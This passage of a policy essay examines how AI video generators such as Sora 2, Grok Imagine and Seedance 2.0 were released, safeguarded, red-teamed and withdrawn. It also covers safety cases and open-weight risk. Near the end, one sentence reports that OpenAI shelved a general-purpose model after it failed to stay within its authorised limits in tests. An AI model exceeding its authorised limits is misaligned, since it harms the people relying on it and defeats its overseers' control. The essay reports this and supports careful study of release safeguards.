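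Recall on a test set may not carry over to real use. OpenAI used red-team findings both to test and to tune its filters, but does not say in the card whether it kept the two sets of prompts apart. If it did not, the filters may have scored better on familiar tricks than they would on new ones. Users may also put far more combined effort into beating the safeguards than testers did, an example Clymer and colleagues gave in 2024 of test conditions differing from real ones. But the test could also understate recall in real use, because red teamers are probably more inventive than a typical abuser, who may type exactly what he wants and give up after a refusal.

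#### Bans and response time

Account rules can limit the number of tries. If the company banned people after three blocked attempts, and tries were independent, each user would have a 4.7% chance of success. About 2,400 of the 50,000 would get a video, down from 13,800. But a user who opened four more accounts would have 15 tries and about a 21% chance, so the company also has to show how hard it is for banned users to return. In their 2025 example, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing this separately. One team attacks the filters without losing its accounts, a second tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds the time lost to each ban to the first team's results.

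A strict rule would also ban innocent people. Sora 2's safeguards wrongly blocked 2.40% of the harmless material in this category. A choreographer who made 100 clips of that kind would have about a 43% chance of at least three false blocks, if the errors were independent. The company would need staff to review cases before banning anyone, which would cost money and give abusers more time.

Response time may matter even more than recall. Suppose someone posts a trick that defeats every filter and one in ten would-be abusers starts using it. About 3,300 videos would get through each day, and the company would pass its monthly limit of 100 within an hour. In the 2025 example, developers are asked to estimate this kind of sudden failure and are allowed one month to correct it, a period that Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in. In a month, 100,000 videos would get through here. Their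 imaginary developer updates its models every 24 hours to fix known weaknesses, but even a day is too long, so this company would need a way to switch off uploads of people within minutes.

On these figures, the company cannot support its claim. It could refuse photos of people, or require the person in the photo to record their consent, and then redo the argument. It could also ask to release the model to fewer people. If it admitted only enough subscribers to make a million videos a month, the same assumptions would give 1,000 attempts and 16 successes, well within the limit. Even if one in ten abusers had a trick that worked every time for a whole month, there would be a little over 100 successes. A company can therefore combine a safety case with staged release, using the evidence to limit the size of each stage.

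The company also has to state in the safety case what would make it withdraw its claim. It could do so if testers using tricks from abusers' forums get past the safeguards more often than it assumed. Another condition could be ten confirmed reports from victims in a month, if the company thinks about one victim in ten will discover the video and report it. Adding a feature or opening the model to a new group would end the claim automatically. Each time, the company would switch off uploads showing people before investigating. Clymer and Gabrieli's paper recommends that outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that approval end immediately if new evidence invalidates it.

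### What the document should contain

A reader should be able to find the following in a safety case for a video generator:

- The model version, features, users and countries it covers, and the date it expires.
- The people whom the product could harm, including those who never use it.
- A claim that evidence could disprove, with a number, a time period and a reason for choosing that number.
- The expected number of attempts, and where that estimate comes from.
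- Results for each safeguard alone and for all of them together.
- The size of each test, how testers found the examples, and whether engineers had already tuned the filters on them.
- Each tester's results, including how long it took to get the first unsafe video.
- The false-block rate, and which users it affects most.
- The damage that would follow if a safeguard suddenly failed, and how quickly the company has shown it can respond.
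- The best argument against launching, written by people outside the product team.
- Who reviewed the case, who paid them, what access they had and what they objected to.
- The results that would stop the launch, fixed before testing began, and the person with authority to stop it.
- The events after launch that would withdraw the claim, and what the company would then switch off.

Some of this would help abusers, particularly examples of prompts that got through. The company could show those parts only to the reviewer and publish the rest. Buhl and colleagues warn that a safety case may be long, technical and only partly public, which makes it hard for others to judge the reviewer's work. Publishing the reviewer's objections would help them judge it without revealing how to get past a filter.

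### Objections and replies

There is no agreed limit on how many sexual deepfakes a product may produce, so a company could set its own limit and then announce that it had met it. The International Civil Aviation Organization partly addresses this problem in aviation by combining five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity and marking some combinations as unacceptable. A similar grid could rank a clip that exposes a real person above one that infringes a film studio's copyright, but someone would still have to set the limit for each.

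Supporters can reply that companies already make this decision without writing it down. When they set a filter's strictness, they choose how many victims to risk in order to annoy fewer customers. Stating a limit lets others dispute that choice. This is a good reason to publish a number, but it doesn't show what the number should be.

A more serious objection is that people write safety cases to defend decisions they have already made. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. Its safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but it was full of errors and missed the key dangers, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. One Nimrod, XV230, later crashed, and the review found the accident had been avoidable.

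Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The faults he listed included routine outsourcing, audits that looked only at process, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. A video company could repeat most of these faults. Its staff might assume that a new model is safe because the previous one caused no scandal, and hire a consultancy to produce a document in time for the launch.

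Haddon-Cave recommended renaming the documents "Risk Cases" so that people would look for what could go wrong. Clymer and Gabrieli's paper goes further and proposes that outside experts write a separate risk case against the release. The people deciding would read both cases, as in a trial, and experts would put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the developer's safety case. The Nimrod's history also suggests that the engineers who run the filters should write the safety case, because they know how the filters fail, and that outsiders should challenge it. Britain's armed forces kept using safety cases after the Nimrod, and their manual now has a chapter on the pitfalls.

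Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that better procedure would be enough. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for the most capable AI models. He argues that reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and that companies would carry on as before with formal approval. His claim about convincing cases is weaker for intimate imagery, because testers can produce the actual harm under controlled conditions and measure how often it happens. His point about pressure applies just as well to a company that wants to launch a video app before its rivals.

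There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan (2016) reported criticism that poor practice had encouraged a "tick-box" approach, and cited studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool. Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners have an interest in thinking so. Serious accidents in nuclear power are so rare that a bad safety case can go undetected for decades. A safety case for a video generator would be tested much sooner. If a company predicted 100 abusive videos a month and investigators confirmed 400 in the first month, that would show the case was wrong.

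Cost and delay are also drawbacks. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of managing risk properly, which a responsible developer should already be paying, from the cost of documenting it, which templates can reduce. Sora 2 was available to the public for less than seven months, and a process as slow as the Nimrod's would have taken several times that long. But after its first safety case, a video company could retest only the parts affected by a new feature, provided it also checked how that feature interacted with the old safeguards. People would have to wait longer for useful tools, but a few weeks' delay seems a small harm compared with thousands of sexual videos that nobody can withdraw.

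Small companies would find it harder to produce a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases work better than fixed rules when good rules are hard to write, the risk is high, and the developers are few and can afford them. Those conditions fit the most advanced general-purpose AI better than they fit video generators, which many smaller firms build into their own products. Some rules for video are also easy to write, such as a ban on animating a photo of a real person without that person's recorded consent. Outsiders could check compliance with a rule like that far more easily than review a long technical argument.

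Clymer and Gabrieli's paper recommends turning the conclusions of safety cases into firm standards wherever possible. A few large developers could do the expensive work of finding out which safeguards work, and smaller companies could then follow the resulting rules. But a rule about photos would not cover a new ability, such as changing what someone says in an existing video, so the developer would still have to make a new safety case for it.

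## The case that commercial pressure weakens release decisions

Staged release and safety cases both need someone willing to delay a launch when the evidence is bad. That person usually works for the company and wants the product to succeed. Critics of commercial pressure think such a person will tend to accept doubtful evidence as good enough when rivals are launching and investors are waiting.

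Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, made the charge most bluntly in *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent six weeks after Sora 2 came out. The group accused OpenAI of repeatedly rushing unsafe products to market to be first, and of following an "ask forgiveness, not permission" business model. It cited deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston made without his consent, and researchers who got past the protections against impersonation within 24 hours of launch. It also described fetish videos, without nudity, of women who had opted in by registering their likeness in the app, so a check for consent alone would not have protected them.

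Public Citizen's staff wanted OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 from its apps, website and API. They also wanted it to adopt a process that "provides guarantees" against profound social risks before any public release. A safety case could not offer such guarantees, since it only argues that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The letter is good evidence that the safeguards failed but weaker evidence of why. These failures could have happened whether the company hurried or took its time and misjudged its users. To blame commercial pressure, critics need to show how it changed a decision. It could have done so in five main ways.

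| Possible effect of pressure | What would show it | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixes a launch date before testing ends | A dated schedule, and test results that came too late to change it | Timing alone |
| It lowers its standards after a rival launches | A written rule allowing this, and a decision that applied it | A published OpenAI rule that does not cover deepfakes |
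| Executives overrule safety staff | A written recommendation and a decision against it | At xAI, mostly unnamed sources; at OpenAI, staff doubts but no reported overruling |
| It publishes safety documents late, or leaves out bad news | Drafts containing findings that the published version lacks | Published documents, which reveal gaps but not motives |
| It loosens safeguards to increase use | Internal comparisons of use under strict and loose settings | Rule changes and executives' public remarks |

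### Launch dates

Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* that OpenAI showed the new Sora app to its employees in late September 2025 and released it at the end of the month. The Sora team had kept its work closely guarded, and some former employees described the team as a startup within a startup. Colleagues outside the team therefore had little time to raise problems before the release.

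OpenAI's rival Meta launched Vibes, its own feed of short AI videos, the week before Sora 2 launched, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's Sora 2 is putting safety and censorship to the test* (2025). OpenAI could hardly have built an app and a new model within a week, but it could have brought the launch forward, though Newsio did not report that it had. Altman said that Sora was partly about building momentum to fund OpenAI's larger ambitions. That gives OpenAI a commercial motive for launching soon, but doesn't show that it launched before its testers had finished.

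In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports came out months before Sora 2, so at most they suggest a habit of hurried testing. OpenAI had filter results ready to publish on the day Sora 2 launched, so at least some of the testing was complete. The claim that OpenAI fixed the launch date first is based only on timing.

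### A rule for responding to rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a highly capable and dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

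*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, keeps all of these conditions except the promise to share information. But it lists them only after a sentence that ends with "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to that sentence.

The conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but would allow it to end up only slightly more careful than that developer. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 90%. If OpenAI dropped to 91%, it would still be the stricter company, yet nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. OpenAI would also have to conclude that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but that is easier to argue once anyone it refuses can go to the rival.

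In OpenAI's defence, a company with no such rule could lower its standards quietly. Having to announce a change would at least give critics something to dispute.

The rule does not directly apply to most harms from video. It covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sexual deepfakes fall far below that. Since OpenAI set no public threshold for launching Sora 2, outsiders could not have told whether the company lowered its standards because of Vibes or a Google model.

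#### The removal of persuasion

The same revision removed persuasion, the category closest to fake news footage, from the risks that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI had considered persuasion when it launched the first Sora, but the framework no longer required it to do so when it launched Sora 2, five and a half months after the revision.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would address these problems through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune described the change as a move from mandatory testing for disinformation to voluntary consideration of it.

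The documents show that OpenAI made the change and gave this reason. They do not link the change to Sora, and inferring a link from the dates would be speculative. The revision also downgraded nuclear and radiological risks, which have no obvious connection to a product OpenAI wanted to sell. That makes a general tightening of the criteria more plausible. However, OpenAI kept nuclear risks in the framework as a subject for further research, whereas it removed persuasion entirely and said only that it would continue to study it elsewhere.

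### Who can overrule the safety staff

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group is supposed to make its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, so there should be a record if leadership overrules the group on a model that the framework covers. Deepfakes fall outside the risks the framework tracks, so it is unclear whether the group ever considered them on Sora 2.

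Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push*, reported for TechCrunch that several current and former OpenAI researchers had expressed doubts about Sora on X. John Hallman, who worked on training OpenAI's models, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary" and that he had felt some concern when he first learned of the plan. Jin and Toonkel reported that the late-September preview divided employees. Some thought an app built around engagement would damage OpenAI's brand, and others worried about letting users make AI videos at all, even with guardrails.

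These accounts show disagreement, but none describes a safety team that recommended delay and was overruled. Hallman commented under his own name, but about the feed, which can be addictive even if nobody makes a deepfake. OpenAI's leaders acknowledged that danger themselves, and the company listed its worries as it launched the app, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*. OpenAI responded that it had designed Sora for creativity rather than engagement, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's Sora app raises tension between mission and profit*.

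On the day it announced Sora's closure in March 2026, OpenAI told employees that Altman would hand over safety and security so that he could concentrate on raising money and obtaining computing power. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, would take over safety, and Greg Brockman, the president, would take over security. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed these details to The Information. The change separated overseeing safety from raising money, which is roughly what someone worried about commercial pressure would want, though critics could reasonably say that it left OpenAI's most powerful executive with less time for safety.

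#### Inside xAI

The accounts from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are more serious. At the turn of 2026, people were using its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress others, including children, in photos. Gold (2026) reports for CNN, in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation*, that at a meeting in the weeks before this spread widely, Musk expressed frustration with the guardrails on Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Three important members of the safety team, including the head of product safety, left xAI in the same period.

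Gold gave no reason for the departures. The three may have resigned in protest, been dismissed, or found better jobs. Even if they left for ordinary reasons, xAI lost experienced safety staff shortly before it needed them. But the timing doesn't show that Musk overruled them.

One of the former xAI employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a version of the complaint that explicitly includes the image model. Musk attributed the wider run of departures to a reorganisation that had required the company to part with some people.

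Former staff may hold grudges, and The Decoder noted that several people who had left were starting their own companies. Still, their account fits CNN's report of the meeting. It also describes Musk intervening on safeguards, and none of the reports about Sora attribute similar intervention to Altman. A leaked memo or a named witness would make the former staff's account much stronger.

It is less clear that the pressure on xAI's staff was commercial. If Musk regards safeguards as censorship, he might want fewer of them even if that earned him nothing. But one former employee said that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" against OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that competition mattered too. The motive affects the remedy, because removing the commercial incentive would not restrain an owner who dislikes safeguards on principle.

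### What testers can say in public

A company under pressure might publish safety documents late or leave out bad news. OpenAI published its system card for Sora 2 on launch day, which was on time but gave outsiders no chance to object beforehand. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for the tracked categories. Deepfakes are not one of them, so a card with little about deepfakes would not break that promise. A company may also leave out results for an innocent reason, such as to hide weaknesses from abusers.

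Testers could fill some of these gaps if they were free to talk, but some of the artists who tested the first Sora said they were not. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reported that a group of these testers shared their access on Hugging Face, a website for AI models, on 26 November 2024, 13 days before the public launch. For a few hours, anyone could make 10-second clips. The group called itself "Sora PR Puppets" and objected to the lack of pay and to pressure to say only positive things, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*.

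The artists wrote in an open letter that OpenAI had promised them a role as early testers, red teamers and creative partners. They said it was instead luring them into "art washing", by which they meant telling the world that Sora was useful to artists. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) quoted their complaint that artists "are not your unpaid R&D". They did not oppose AI in art but disagreed with how OpenAI had run the programme and was shaping the tool before release, according to ForkLog.

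OpenAI rejected the accusations, saying that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards, and that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback. But it required the artists to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Confidentiality rules are normal for unreleased products, but this one meant that the public learned about the trial mainly from OpenAI.

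The protest was mostly about pay and publicity, and is not evidence that OpenAI skipped safety tests. It does weaken the trial as evidence of safety, because artists who feel they can only praise a product are unlikely to report its faults. Limiting access to chosen testers also failed to contain the model, since a few of them opened it to everyone. OpenAI stopped the leak within hours by suspending access for all the artists, which was possible only because the model still ran on computers it controlled.

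### Loosening safeguards to gain users

If looser safeguards bring in users, a company that needs growth has a reason to loosen them. xAI is the most striking example of safety failures coinciding with heavy use. Gold reported that Musk and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, boasted at the height of the undressing scandal that X was seeing some of its highest engagement ever. That week, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, $5 billion more than its target.

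The boasts are on the public record, but they don't show what caused the engagement. Some people were presumably on X to make the images, others to complain about them, and many for unrelated reasons. The investors may have committed their money before the scandal began. Still, the figures show that neither heavy use nor investment collapsed straight away, so xAI's executives had little immediate financial reason to act. They did then restrict one way of making images to paying subscribers.

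OpenAI initially let Sora 2 users generate copyrighted material unless rights holders opted out, and Public Citizen complained of clips showing SpongeBob SquarePants cooking meth. Jin and Toonkel described the copyright guardrails as fairly loose and reported that the app reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, even though people needed an invitation. Familiar characters probably helped, but OpenAI has not released figures that would separate their effect from people's curiosity about putting themselves in videos.

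OpenAI also relaxed a rule after launch by accepting photos of family and friends if the uploader said those people had consented. This fits both the critics' account of a company trying to revive an app that was losing users and OpenAI's original plan to start strictly and allow more as it learned. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without knowing what OpenAI had learned about photo uploads before it changed the rule.

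The design of the feed raises a similar problem. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers said they wanted people to create videos rather than scroll through them. Nearly all users made something on their first day, and 70% did so when they returned. This may be healthier than passive scrolling, but every extra video is another chance for abuse, so a team that succeeds in encouraging creativity could also give its filters far more to catch.

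### Pressure towards safety

Executives can reply that scandals are bad for business. Some of OpenAI's own staff opposed the Sora app because they feared it would damage the brand. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI was testing a version of Sora with safeguards for companies such as Disney, so stronger safeguards could have brought in revenue.

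This incentive best protects people who can hurt the company. OpenAI restricted videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and other public figures, but only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to Fortune (2025). Disney could offer a company money or threaten it, and the day before it announced the OpenAI deal, it sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale. A woman whose former partner puts her in a sexual video has no licensing deal to withdraw and may not want publicity, so commercial incentives protect her less reliably than they protect Disney's characters.

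OpenAI and Google have also held back features that would have attracted users. Sora 2 launched without video uploads, and Google delayed speech editing in Gemini Omni. These decisions are good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that companies will release anything that sells. They are consistent with a milder version, that executives accept small commercial losses but resist large ones.

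In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The decision could cost OpenAI a lot of money, so the company does sometimes stop a release because of a test result. But GPT-6.1 Astra is not a media model, and a system that exceeds its instructions could harm OpenAI or its paying customers. OpenAI has a stronger business reason to worry about that than about a deepfake of someone who isn't a customer.

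### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, about four and a half months after Public Citizen demanded its withdrawal. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. This timing alone does not show that the critics brought about the closure.

Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who referred to the company's narrower focus and growing demand for computing power, and said that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. In another statement, to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said it was directing its computing power to the uses that produced the most long-term economic value. Neither statement mentioned deepfakes or any other safety problem.

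The reporting also suggests that money was a factor. Jin and Toonkel cited an unnamed person who said Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. Its users peaked at about a million worldwide and then fell below 500,000, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. At that level, the loss would be at least $2 per user per day. OpenAI needed chips for a forthcoming model and for coding and business products, where it was behind Anthropic. It was also preparing to go public, and it cancelled training of a new video model for ChatGPT after working out the cost.

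The size of the loss is uncertain. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeated a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day to generate users' videos. The two figures differ partly because one measures spending and the other measures loss, and they may refer to different months, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Semafor also quoted an OpenAI executive who had called the cost "completely unsustainable". The exact figure matters little here because the official statements, the unnamed sources and the falling use all support the same explanation.

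Safety may still have played a part. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) noted that the app had raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* mentioned copyright trouble and internal fears that low-quality videos would damage the brand. Such concerns make an unprofitable product easier to abandon, but no available account describes a safety finding that led OpenAI to close Sora.

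The closure therefore shows how strongly commercial considerations can influence access to a video generator, though in this case they reduced it. Many of Disney's executives heard about the decision less than an hour before the announcement. Nothing in OpenAI's stated reasons suggests that it would have closed Sora if the product had been profitable. Users still had alternatives. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported for The Verge that industry sources thought Sora had already fallen behind competing video generators.

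## The case that limits on access achieve little

People who lost Sora in 2026 could switch to another video generator, and some of those generators can never be withdrawn. Sceptics of access limits think this makes one company's careful launch largely pointless.

People who make this case usually cite Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in 2022 while OpenAI still had a waitlist for DALL·E 2. A few years later, people were downloading its two most popular versions 5 million times a month, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). OpenAI's control over access to DALL·E 2 only briefly limited who could make realistic AI images.

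### How close open video models have come

Open video models took longer to catch up. Rankings usually give each model an Elo score, calculated from people's votes between pairs of clips. In February 2026, OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* gave 1171 to Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5, 1130 to Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and 1110 to Lightricks' LTX-2. All three scored higher than the first Sora, at 1071, but none made the top 20.

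The gap between closed and open models was wide for video with sound. In a table that included models released up to May, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* scored Seedance 2.0, a closed model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, at 1,211 and the best open model, LTX-2.3 Fast, at 976. Under the standard Elo formula, that difference means viewers would prefer Seedance about four times in five.

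On 31 July, MiniMax announced that it would publish the weights of H3, the model that Suno adapted for its video tool. 雷峰网's *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源*, a Chinese news article, described H3 as the first flagship video model on a par with Seedance 2.0 that would be available to everyone. Votes on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* supported the comparison, giving Seedance 2.0 a score of 1,191, H3 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1,182, differences well within the margin of error. The leaderboard measures how well models animate a still picture, which is also how someone would make a deepfake from a photograph.

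Other developers quickly made H3 easier to run. In just over three weeks, it had more than 24 million downloads and 300 public derivatives, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026). One team reduced its memory use so that it would run on more consumer graphics cards, and a programmer wrote software to run it on Macs. One developer may download the same files many times, but interest in H3 clearly extended beyond researchers. By 1 September, fal (2026), a company that hosts AI models, was advertising a retrained H3 that made a five-second clip in about three seconds.

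The claim that open models have caught up depends heavily on H3, though. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which includes models released up to October, H3 scores 1159 and the best model not built on it, LTX-2.5 Fast, scores 939. No Wan or HunyuanVideo model is listed, and Artificial Analysis did not mark Alibaba's later Wan 2.6 as open in its May table. If MiniMax had kept H3 closed, sceptics would have had a much weaker argument in late 2026. But it released the weights, and in November an open model was still among the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

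### Who decides, and who can check

A company that limits access also chooses who benefits. In early 2026, ByteDance reportedly required business customers in China to commit at least 10 million yuan ($1.45 million) before it would negotiate access to Seedance 2.0 (The Decoder, *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*). In October, it offered a sharper 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to 20 studios and directors (EconoTimes, *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K*, 2026). An independent film-maker may be no more likely than a studio to abuse the model, but has much less chance of getting access.

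*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for openness. Its 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profits, though a few worked for companies with an interest in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The paper argues that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may produce, whereas people who have the weights can set different rules. A sex educator and a children's broadcaster, for example, need different filters.

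Open weights also help people study harms. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model's safety filters can make some research impossible, and that companies regularly retire models, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them. A researcher who measured how often Sora 2 produced violent clips in 2025 can't rerun the test now. Open models can also help with defence, because a team building a deepfake detector can use them to generate as many training examples as it likes.

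Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits have limits. Publishing weights does not reveal what data a developer trained on, and it does little to reduce the concentration of chips and computing power in a few firms. A company could also serve many of the same purposes by giving researchers private access to its weights, but it would then choose who could scrutinize its model.

### The marginal-risk test

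Kapoor and colleagues propose judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their assessment has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that would exist without the model, describes the defences that would exist without it, presents evidence that the model adds harm, explains how difficult that added harm is to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations did not compare models systematically with what was already available.

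The test does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from using open models to look for software vulnerabilities, but "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models still added to the risk because users could adapt them to a particular person, share the adapted models with people who had no technical skill, and bypass any filter.

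Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop these models from spreading, because many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They favoured acting against versions tailored to make intimate imagery and against the sites that distribute it.

A company deciding whether to restrict its own video app can apply the same reasoning. Suppose the app animates photos of people, and 10,000 users a month would each make one sexual video of someone they know. If the company blocks photos of people, some of those users will make the video with another tool, so the block prevents only the videos the others would have made. The shares of users who switch tools, given below, are invented.

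| What else the users could turn to | Share who would switch | Videos prevented each month |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model that makes poor video and needs an expensive graphics card | 5% | 9,500 |
| A downloadable model as good as the app, which takes an evening to install | 20% | 8,000 |
| An unfiltered website as good and as easy as the app | 90% | 1,000 |

Between the first two rows, the alternative gets better and its cost falls, but most users still don't bother. Ease makes a bigger difference than quality or cost in this example. Reach also matters, because if only 100 of the app's users would have made such a video, the company could prevent at most 100. Sceptics who say that limits achieve little are in effect claiming that most real abusers are in the last row. H3's Elo score can't be used to test that claim, because it measures how good the clips look, not how many people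 would take the trouble to install the model.

The test has other gaps. Kapoor and colleagues note that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers, which were OpenAI's main reason for releasing in stages. A comparison made on launch day can also go out of date. An assessment of H3 on 31 July would have missed the faster version that fal was selling a month later.

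### What people did with open image models

The best count of deepfake tools covers images, not video. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected data on every model variant tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share modified image generators. They found 34,439 variants, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times in total. The subjects included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

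Most of these variants were small add-ons made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a model to depict a new face without retraining all of it. According to online guides, making one took only 20 photos, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model. About 2,000 of them were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women.

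Neither count shows how many sexual images people made. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and people use downloaded models in private. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy", and 77 were tagged "nude", but uploaders had reason to hide their purpose because Civitai banned sexual images of real people.

These figures partly support the sceptics, since someone refused by DALL·E could find a ready-made alternative. But they also weaken the argument that another open model adds little. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when Flux was released, so anyone applying the marginal-risk test carelessly could have said that comparable tools already existed. Some people may have remade old deepfake models with Flux, in which case the number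 of victims may have risen less than the number of variants.

The study also suggests that websites hosting these models can restrict them. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to make photorealistic images of children, which Civitai strictly prohibited, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Civitai was much less strict about variants depicting adults. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, so banning a few prolific accounts might have removed a noticeable share of them.

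### Seedance 2.0

Sceptics also argue that if one company holds back, its rivals will release anyway. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 is a useful test of this, because it was among the best video generators of 2026 and American critics had little direct power over ByteDance.

ByteDance opened a trial version of Seedance 2.0 to users in China on Saturday 7 February. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, a popular technology presenter, showed that the model could recreate his voice, his office and the back of his body from a single photo, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. By 10 February, ByteDance had suspended the photo-to-voice feature, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). It also stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references, and required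 users who wanted to appear in their own clips to record their face and voice first, according to The News International's *ByteDance suspends viral Seedance 2.0 photo-to-voice feature*. ByteDance officially launched the model in China on Thursday 12 February.

Users then made videos of a fistfight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt and a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool. Disney, Netflix, Warner Bros, Paramount Skydance and Sony sent cease-and-desist letters while Seedance 2.0 was available only in China (Ortutay, 2026, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*). ByteDance had planned to open an API to the rest of the world on 24 February, according to LatestLY's *Seedance 2.0 Release Date*, and The Decoder gave a later target of mid-March. On 16 March, sources close to the company confirmed that it had paused the global release (Caixin, 2026, *ByteDance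 Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*). Meanwhile, paying users in China complained that the new filters were rejecting harmless prompts.

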